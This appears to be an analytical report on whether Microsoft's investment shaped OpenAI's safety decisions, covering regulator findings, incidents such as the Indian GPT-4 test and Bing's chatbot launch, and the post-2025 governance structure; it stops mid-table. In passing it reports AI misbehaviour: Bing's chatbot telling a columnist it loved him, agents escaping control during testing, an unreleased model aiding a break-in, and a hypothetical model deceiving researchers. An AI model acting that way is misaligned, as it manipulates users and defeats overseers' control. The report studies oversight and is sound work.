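In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The level of control had not changed, so there was no merger to review. The regulator said it relied particularly on recent developments that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The most important of these was only six weeks old, and the CMA didn't say what it would have decided a year earlier.

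This kind of influence is hard to measure by counting refusals. Microsoft's Wetter testified that the company had never rejected a request under its approval rights, according to GeekWire. Microsoft may have used its power sparingly, or OpenAI may have asked only for things it expected Microsoft to approve.

### The American and European reviews

The European Commission had earlier reached a similar conclusion. EU merger law applies when one company gains lasting "decisive influence" over another, a higher threshold than material influence. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but that the Commission would ask further questions about whether exclusive terms in their agreement harmed competitors.

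A January 2025 report by the FTC's staff covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. The agency used its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing, and its staff studied contracts and internal documents from all five companies.

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They warned that such rights might let cloud companies influence developers, but added that companies varied in how much they had used these rights. The staff combined or anonymised much of the information to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which findings concern Microsoft.

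The report also describes "circular spending," in which an AI developer must spend much of an investment on the investor's own cloud services. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) notes that much of Microsoft's funding for OpenAI came as credits for Azure. Such credits make an investor harder to replace because, unlike cash, they can't be spent with another supplier.

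The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the commissioners, two of whom, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. In November 2024 the agency had separately opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its AI investments.

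### Why these findings don't settle independence on safety

The British and European decisions are reasonable evidence against the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's board could act independently on safety.

Competition regulators ask whether a partnership could leave customers with fewer choices or shut out rivals. The CMA examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's "policy," by which it meant OpenAI's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and commercial goals. It studied cloud contracts, investors and product deals, but not whether directors had enough information to judge a dangerous model or would delay one that Microsoft wanted to sell.

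A board can also have the final say and still be reluctant to use it. Suppose a new model fails a safety test after Microsoft has promised it to customers. Microsoft can't order the model's release, so it doesn't have de facto control. But the directors may approve the model anyway if they believe that OpenAI would lose computing power or its next investment by delaying. Under merger law, this would correctly count as influence rather than control, but the public would face the same risk as if Microsoft had ordered the release.

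Microsoft's influence could also make OpenAI more careful. Microsoft sells to banks, hospitals and governments, and a dangerous failure would damage its reputation as well as OpenAI's. An investor with a strong interest in safety might press for more testing than OpenAI's managers wanted. The extent of Microsoft's influence is therefore not enough to predict how Microsoft will use it.

The events of November 2023 bear more directly on the safety question than any merger ruling, but they are an imperfect test. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive and wouldn't explain why. If they had instead postponed a model and published the test it had failed, many employees might have supported them, and Microsoft would have found it harder to offer jobs to those who disagreed. The crisis still shows that the board's legal authority wasn't enough once OpenAI's staff and main supplier were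 prepared to go on without the board.

OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research, safety work and commercial products. The regulator agreed that OpenAI chose which models to develop, but made no separate finding about safety.

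## Whether investor ties changed safety decisions

Critics' most serious charge is that OpenAI has already tested models less, released them sooner or weakened a safeguard because of its ties to Microsoft. Microsoft clearly influenced OpenAI's commercial plans, but that doesn't prove the charge, because a company can defer to an investor on prices and sales targets without interfering with its safety staff's work.

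### What would show that an investor changed a decision

To show that investor ties changed a safety decision, the evidence would have to identify a decision about testing, release, safeguards or safety commitments, and give good reason to think that OpenAI would otherwise have decided differently. It would also have to show how the investor affected the decision. For example, Microsoft might have used a contractual right or made a request, or OpenAI's executives might have believed that the next investment depended on a launch.

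Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Microsoft, but some evidence would be nearly conclusive, such as an email about Microsoft's next payment in which an executive overruled safety staff who had recommended a month's delay. A skipped safety review is weaker evidence, because people skip reviews for many reasons. Timing is weaker still, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for years and almost any mistake it made in that period would coincide with the dependence.

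Executives who anticipate an investor's wishes may never write them down, so the lack of an incriminating email doesn't prove that OpenAI decided freely. But critics can't treat missing evidence as a sign of hidden pressure either, because that would make their claim impossible to disprove.

### A Charter promise that Microsoft could block

The best-documented effect of Microsoft's money is on a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI and to help it instead. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, describes a dispute over the first Microsoft deal, in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the negotiations, with keeping that promise at the top.

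Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He said Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei now competes with OpenAI, so he has a motive to portray the company unfavourably. But the evidence for the provision doesn't depend on his memory, because the internal memo that GeekWire found, also from June 2019, lists mergers among the decisions that needed investors' approval.

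OpenAI very probably gave an outsider this veto to get the investment, since it had little other reason to do so. Microsoft may have wanted only the ordinary protection that large investors ask for, and may not have thought about the Charter. That is a good defence of its motives, but a term with an ordinary commercial purpose can still weaken a safety promise.

The practical effect is much less clear, because OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging and Microsoft never used its veto. The veto weakened a safeguard, but there is no sign that it affected how OpenAI tested or released a model.

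### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, said that such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave an example from 2022, when Microsoft was quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India.

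Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In the article, which NZ Herald republished, he said he had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the DSB's approval. He said the board then learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

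Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer pointed out that this disputed story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, but that statement could be true even if Microsoft later tested GPT-4.

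Later reports and testimony seem to strengthen Kokotajlo's account. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB evaluated it. If Madhyamam is right about the confirmation, Microsoft's denial went uncorrected for nearly two years.

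OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the test through official channels. Altman did not mention it during a briefing with them in December 2022 that lasted many hours. As McCauley left, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored." But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls it one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman a year later.

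It isn't clear whether OpenAI tried to prevent the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, but also that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership. Neither the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes nor the press reports of Campbell's testimony mention any such advice. Madhyamam may have confused the Indian test with the 2023 launch of Bing's chatbot, which OpenAI reportedly warned against.

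Microsoft's ties to OpenAI made this lapse possible. Microsoft could run the test only because its licence gave it access to OpenAI's models, and it could apparently do so without waiting for the body that was meant to check them. This influence was more direct than financial pressure because Microsoft didn't need to persuade anyone at OpenAI.

Critics would need more evidence to show that Microsoft changed one of OpenAI's own decisions. The most relevant decision is how OpenAI responded to the test. Its representatives on the DSB might have dropped the matter because they feared offending their main investor, or because they thought the test had done no harm. Nobody has published minutes or messages that would show which reason was the real one.

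There is a fairly innocent explanation for the episode. Microsoft may have thought that a limited test didn't count as a release, and the rules may have been unsettled. Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, which suggests that the DSB did not yet exist in its later form. Campbell herself also said that the model did not present a huge risk.

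She objected to the precedent, testifying that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" so that people could rely on its safety processes. This is a good argument, because if a company didn't wait for a review of a fairly safe model, nobody can be confident that it will wait for one of a dangerous model. The test also produced warnings that a careful review might have used. Fortune (2023) found that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot's disturbing behavior months before it became notorious in the United States.

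### Bing's chatbot in 2023

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. Within days it was giving inaccurate and sometimes disturbing answers. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it was in love with him, and that he wasn't happily married. Microsoft and OpenAI both hurried to reassure the public.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about this kind of problem. According to Warren's summary in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing because reducing the strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead.

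This case is better evidence of OpenAI's preferences than the Indian test. If the report is right, OpenAI wanted a slower launch, and Microsoft, its largest investor, made OpenAI's model available to the public sooner. But Microsoft was deciding about its own product, so the case shows that an investor could disregard OpenAI's caution, but not that the investor made OpenAI less cautious.

Shaw said, however, that the joint review body had approved the release. OpenAI's staff may have given informal warnings while its representatives on the body voted yes, or the body may have known about the problems and thought them tolerable. If OpenAI's representatives approved a launch they believed was premature, their reasons would matter. The approval might be the example of investor pressure that critics are looking for, or an ordinary compromise over a chatbot that was odd but not dangerous.

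Competition with Google explains Microsoft's haste at least as well as its investment in OpenAI does. Microsoft's Kevin Scott had written in 2019 that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models, and a search engine that could chat was a rare chance to take users from Google. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the launch as evidence that companies may deploy systems before they are ready in order to win a race. It adds that because Bing was not highly dangerous, the launch tells us little about how companies would handle a system that was.

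Microsoft's executives may also have sincerely believed that an early launch was the best way to find problems. Yusuf Mehdi, who headed Microsoft's consumer marketing, argued that month that a company can't perfect a product in a laboratory and has to "test it with people," according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft had first offered the chatbot to a limited number of users. Mehdi's argument is reasonable when the likely harm is an upsetting conversation, but it is weak for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers, because the first failure might do serious harm.

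The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, Microsoft's safety practices matter as much as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's careful work between training and release may not protect the public. The post's author later doubted that Microsoft had full, immediate access to OpenAI's models, because Bing did not seem to use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A commenter guessed that Microsoft had taken the model at an earlier stage and adjusted it separately. If so, people using Bing in February had a model without some of the safety training that OpenAI gave the version it released in March.

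### The $100 million revenue target

The 2022 revenue target is a more conventional kind of influence. According to GeekWire's description of Murati's notes, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion.

Altman needed little persuading. In the previous round of negotiations, in February 2021, he had told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can." He also offered to move significantly from the proposed terms.

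The investor's influence on OpenAI is well documented, but its known result was a larger sales team. Nobody has identified a test that OpenAI cut short, or a launch it brought forward, to reach the target. Even ChatGPT, which later brought in far more than $100 million, started as a free product, so its launch did not directly help meet the target.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, who later led the company's long-term safety research with Sutskever, emailed board members that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else," with work on capabilities second and safety third. Campbell likewise testified that OpenAI had become more of "a product-focused organization" during her time there. Both were well placed to notice such a change, but neither is on record blaming Microsoft for it.

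OpenAI might have pursued revenue just as hard with a different investor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, and anyone who lends or invests billions wants some prospect of a return. Campbell accepted under cross-examination that building AGI probably required significant funding. But according to Piedmont Exedra, she also said that so much computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." If she is right, OpenAI's leaders chose a strategy that required the money, and Microsoft's expectations followed from that choice.

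The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's staffing and budget records for 2022. If OpenAI had moved people from safety work to sales or product launches in order to reach $100 million, the target would be evidence of the harm critics allege.

### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. Murati, then its chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, by Peters, describes the video deposition in which she accused him of making a false statement. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no," according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

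She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, who replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal."

Accounts differ on whether the model then got a safety review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the trial that Altman released it without one. TokenFeed, in an account of the deposition, writes that Murati made sure the DSB reviewed the model anyway. Neither is firm evidence, because Molo was putting assumed facts to an expert witness and TokenFeed's account is second-hand. If Murati insisted on a review, the safeguard worked only because she didn't rely on Altman's word.

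The expert witness, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and had to assume that Molo's facts were true, so he adds nothing to the evidence about what Altman did. But his reasoning is sound, because directors can't rely on a review process if the chief executive can wrongly declare that it doesn't apply.

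The published testimony contains no evidence linking this lapse to Microsoft. Microsoft might have welcomed an earlier release, but it also took part in the DSB, so avoiding the board would have kept both companies' reviewers from seeing the model.

Altman's management habits are a better explanation. At the December 2022 briefing where he didn't mention India, he assured directors that a safety panel had approved several features planned for GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones, which would let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks or deploy it as a personal assistant. In both cases, Altman described an approval or exemption that didn't exist. He may have misunderstood what colleagues told him, or he may have said whatever would keep a launch moving. Either would be a governance problem even without Microsoft's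 involvement.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, which might have been worth more than $1 billion.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it actually received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI broke up the team the following year.

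The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023 and probably bought more later. But its total would have had to grow tenfold for 2 percent of the new amount to equal 20 percent of the old. The team lasted less than a year, so growth is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some of the researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. If they were right, Microsoft benefited, since it received a share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so OpenAI couldn't rent more chips for the team from another company. Microsoft may therefore have contributed to the shortage without expressing a view on safety research.

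But that is only a possibility, and OpenAI would have been short of chips under almost any arrangement. In January 2023, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that it was giving people a poor experience, and that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up for ChatGPT. Any company with that many potential customers would be tempted to give them its best hardware.

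OpenAI may also have promised more than it intended to deliver. Leike called the commitment "a pretty effective retention tool," meaning that it helped persuade worried researchers to stay. If Murati was right that nobody could have met it, the important mistake was making the promise, and no investor is known to have asked for one. OpenAI's records of how it allocated chips, and of who refused the team's requests and why, would help distinguish between these explanations.

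### GPT-4o's week of testing

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to go through its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three complained that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

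The Post reported that the testers finished in a week. Fortune (2024) heard from its own sources that they had nine days. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

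OpenAI had prepared for the tight schedule. Weeks earlier, the team had practised the tests and put human evaluators in several cities on standby. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. Murati and other leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the new one produced alarming results.

Because OpenAI had a fallback plan, a bad result could still have changed what it released. Even the unhappy employees expected the model to pass. So although the deadline reduced the time for testing and for thinking about the results, it probably didn't lead OpenAI to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

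Neither the Post nor Fortune connects the launch date to Microsoft or any other investor. Leaders might have chosen it because of a competitor, a marketing plan or an optimistic guess about when the model would be ready. Companies without outside investors also set launch dates too early. Evidence of a link would most likely be in the messages in which OpenAI's leaders chose the date.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

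The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a harder case because OpenAI itself said the model could do serious damage. It is also the clearest example of OpenAI's caution.

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. It promised to expand its tests, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The company used the time to add monitoring and better isolate its test environments. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

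On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, quotes OpenAI's phrase "years of research and big bets" in his headline as the reason for releasing it anyway. If that were the whole argument, it would be a poor one, because money already spent on a model has no bearing on whether it is safe.

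OpenAI's official reasoning is different. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, and OpenAI says it put them in place. It treated the rating as a reason to add protections, not as a ban on release. OpenAI gave only a restricted group access to Astra's strongest hacking tools. It also warned customers that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

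A company that cared only about pleasing investors would have been reluctant to annoy its customers like this. But the release came less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning, which left outside testers short of time. The Safeguards Report is unpublished, so readers can't tell whether the decision was reasonable or rushed.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release Astra. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was competing with Anthropic for business customers. But no published document or testimony connects the release date to a request from Microsoft or another investor. One of Microsoft's incentives to hurry had weakened, because OpenAI's revenue payments to it have been capped since April 2026. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap anyway, a month's delay affects the timing of those payments more than their total. Microsoft still owned about a quarter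 of OpenAI, however, and would have benefited from anything that raised the company's value.

The best evidence of schedule pressure in 2026 concerns other models. When employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to keep to the release schedule. If the report is accurate, a commercial deadline weakened a safeguard. The report doesn't identify who wanted the deadline, and OpenAI's executives and employees, many of whom own shares, could have wanted it without any encouragement from outside investors.

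### Labs with other backers

If Microsoft were the main cause of OpenAI's lapses, laboratories with different backers should behave noticeably better. The comparison gives critics only limited help.

Anthropic has taken billions from Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing power. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability, and worked with leading security companies to fix flaws the model had found. In June, however, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also restricted Astra before releasing it generally, but made the change much faster. Anthropic has also given METR deeper access than OpenAI has given any assessor, so money from a cloud company doesn't prevent a laboratory from doing more on safety than its competitors.

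Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI have evidently not been enough to make his own company, xAI, safe. He testified at the trial that the people who build AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns," and that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. He later acknowledged that xAI is also a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* notes that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and created sexual images of adults without their consent. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's lawyers, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

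Google pays for its AI research from its own profits and doesn't need a partner like Microsoft. But in his 2023 email, Leike wrote that companies such as Google were learning that they should "deploy faster and ignore safety problems." He was describing a competitor from the outside, so he may have been unfair. If he was right, competition can make a company rush even when it has no outside backer, and OpenAI's own launches were part of the reason Google rushed.

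These comparisons are limited because there are only a few leading laboratories, they differ in many ways besides their funding, and all of them need enormous amounts of money. None is a nonprofit funded by donations, so nobody can compare OpenAI with a similar laboratory that has no commercial backer. The evidence can cast doubt on the idea that Microsoft is an unusually harmful investor, but it can't show that commercial funding in general is harmless.

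OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft in 2025 and 2026 as it found other suppliers and investors, but it still released GPT-4.1 without a system card, left GPT-5.4 Pro out of a system card, and lost control of agents during testing. If Microsoft's influence had been the main problem, such lapses should have become rarer. Competition and management habits are a simpler explanation, though the new suppliers and investors might have replaced Microsoft as sources of pressure.

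### When an investor might want more caution

Besides protecting its reputation with business customers, Microsoft has a legal reason to want OpenAI to be careful, because it can be sued over OpenAI's conduct. Musk and The New York Times have each sued both companies, the Times for copyright infringement. Those cases weren't about dangerous models, but someone harmed by such a model would have a similar incentive to sue Microsoft, which has more money than OpenAI.

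Microsoft could act on these interests through the DSB. As a joint board, it gave Microsoft's reviewers, who didn't report to Altman, a chance to object to a release. If they had insisted on longer tests, the partnership would have made OpenAI safer.

There is little evidence that investor ties changed safety decisions. A Microsoft policy paper includes a case study on how the company applied its responsible AI approach to the new Bing, which at least suggests that its staff did safety work on the product. But a company's description of its own work is weak evidence, and Microsoft reportedly launched Bing's chatbot against OpenAI's advice. In that case, it put beating Google ahead of protecting its reputation.

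Customers can also push for either stronger or weaker safeguards. A bank will want to know that a model won't leak its records or attack another company's servers, but it may complain if Astra's safeguards stop a long, harmless task halfway through. An investor that listens to customers will therefore want enough safety to avoid a scandal, but not necessarily enough to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

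### Grading the evidence

The grades below measure the strength of the evidence that investor ties changed a safety decision or commitment, not how serious each lapse was. A grade of "Strong" requires documents or sworn testimony for both the change and the investor's part in it.

| Case | What happened | Link to Microsoft | Best rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merger veto, 2019** | Microsoft gained the power to block one way of keeping a Charter promise | Contract term | Ordinary protection for an investor | Strong for the promise, none for any model |
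| **GPT-4 in India, 2022** | Microsoft tested the model before the DSB had reviewed it | Microsoft ran the test under its licence | Unsettled rules and a low-risk model | Strong that the partnership allowed the lapse, weak that it changed OpenAI's own decisions |
| **Revenue target, 2022** | OpenAI expanded its sales effort | Altman passed on Microsoft's expectations | OpenAI needed revenue whoever its investor was | Weak, because no safety decision is known |
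| **Bing's chatbot, 2023** | Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's reported warnings | Microsoft controlled the product | Competition with Google | Moderate that Microsoft disregarded OpenAI's caution, weak that it reduced it |
| **GPT-4 Turbo, 2023** | Altman wrongly told Murati that the model needed no DSB review | None known | Management habits or a misunderstanding | None |
| **Superalignment, 2023–24** | The team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised | Microsoft supplied the chips and shared the revenue | An unrealistic promise and a shortage of chips | Weak |
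| **GPT-4o, 2024** | OpenAI squeezed its tests into about a week | None known | An overambitious launch date | None |
| **GPT-6 Astra, 2026** | OpenAI released a model it rated Critical, with added safeguards | Microsoft stood to gain, but no request is known | Competition, or an honest belief that the safeguards were adequate | None |

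## Safeguards since the 2025 restructuring and the arrival of other investors

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the clearest authority to stop OpenAI from releasing an unsafe model under pressure from investors. The committee kept this authority when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, largely because two state attorneys general insisted.

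OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have turned the nonprofit into a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. Two attorneys general investigated the plan: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return for not objecting. The main official texts are OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) and the list of commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

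### How a 26 percent owner keeps control

A share in a company usually carries both a claim on the profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. Founders of technology companies, for example, often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation, similarly holds "Class N" shares in the PBC, which carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did after the restructuring, but neither Microsoft nor any other investor can appoint directors.

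The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares this power. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove directors too, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the stakes of October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the support of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Microsoft could have blocked such a removal by joining the Foundation in opposing it, because the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft 27 percent and the others only 47 percent. Removal gets easier as new investment dilutes the Foundation's stake, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

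Under the California agreement, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors. This gives the Foundation a veto over structural changes much like the one Microsoft had under the 2019 partnership agreement.

The Foundation's board could give up its special shares. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material weakening of the shares' rights. The state's attorney general can't veto such a change, but can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and has some time to go to court.

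### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee oversees how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls develop and deploy models. It can demand extra safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if a model falls below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's policy. This matters because those thresholds cover only a few kinds of risk. OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

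The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must be a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC. He can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they are told about safety. This should prevent a repeat of 2022, when directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, as long as executives tell the PBC's board about such plans. Kolter's rights don't help if executives withhold something from both boards. The assessors who now work inside OpenAI give the committee another source of information.

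In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano helped develop training AI models with human feedback while at OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so his appointment met the states' requirement for a second director who serves the Foundation alone.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A director who joins with these stated views is unlikely to automatically approve management's proposals,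 but he is only one member of the board.

The full extent of the committee's authority is not public. The California agreement refers to a board resolution of September 2024 and to the contract between the Foundation and the PBC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and any other documents that describe the committee's responsibilities. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many members must agree to halt a model, or exactly which decisions need the committee's approval. The campaign also doubts that part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and experts.

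### Who can enforce the company's duties

The directors of an ordinary PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This standard is loose enough that a director who approved a risky but profitable product after weighing all three would usually have a good defence.

On safety and security, a stricter rule requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director would break this rule by voting to release a seemingly unsafe model because OpenAI needed the money. The violation would be hard to prove, though, because the director could claim to have thought the model was safe.

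The stricter rule doesn't cover everything OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, which the company could use to try to weaken the safety laws that apply to it. It could also be unclear whether the rule covers decisions about how much computing power to give safety researchers, which concern both safety and the budget. The committee may be able to settle some of these cases itself, because the rule expressly covers all of its members' actions and decisions.

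Under Delaware law only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue a PBC for failing to balance these interests properly, and in a private company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so 2 percent came to about $17 billion. Only shareholders with very large combined stakes could have sued, and they had little reason to object to OpenAI putting profit first.

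The attorneys general fill some of this gap because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice. An attorney general could therefore sue if the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, for example by leaving reckless people in charge of the PBC.

The agreement with California also makes the state's supervision more regular. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute about it.

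### If the committee halted a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a valuable new model that falls below all of the company's danger thresholds. An outside assessor tells the committee that the model deceives researchers in a way OpenAI's own tests missed. The committee wants to delay the launch for three months. Management thinks the finding is overblown and expects a competitor to launch a similar model within weeks.

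On paper, the committee would prevail over management. Management could appeal to the PBC's board, but those directors must also ignore the lost sales, and the published terms give them no power to overrule the committee. Management would do better to appeal to the Foundation's board, which could change the committee's powers or membership, and most of whose members also sit on the PBC's board. The Foundation would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," which may or may not include replacing a committee member who won't give way.

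The published terms don't require OpenAI to tell the public, or even the attorneys general, that the committee has halted a model or that management is contesting the decision. The attorneys general might learn of it at a quarterly meeting or from an employee. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to California's attorney general.

The committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, but not Microsoft. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed the model. Whether Microsoft would have to respect a halt depends on contract terms that neither company has published.

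If management defied the committee, several parties could act. Most of them could also do something in the opposite case, in which the committee approved a model that it should have stopped:

| Who | If OpenAI releases a model the committee has halted | If the committee approves a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
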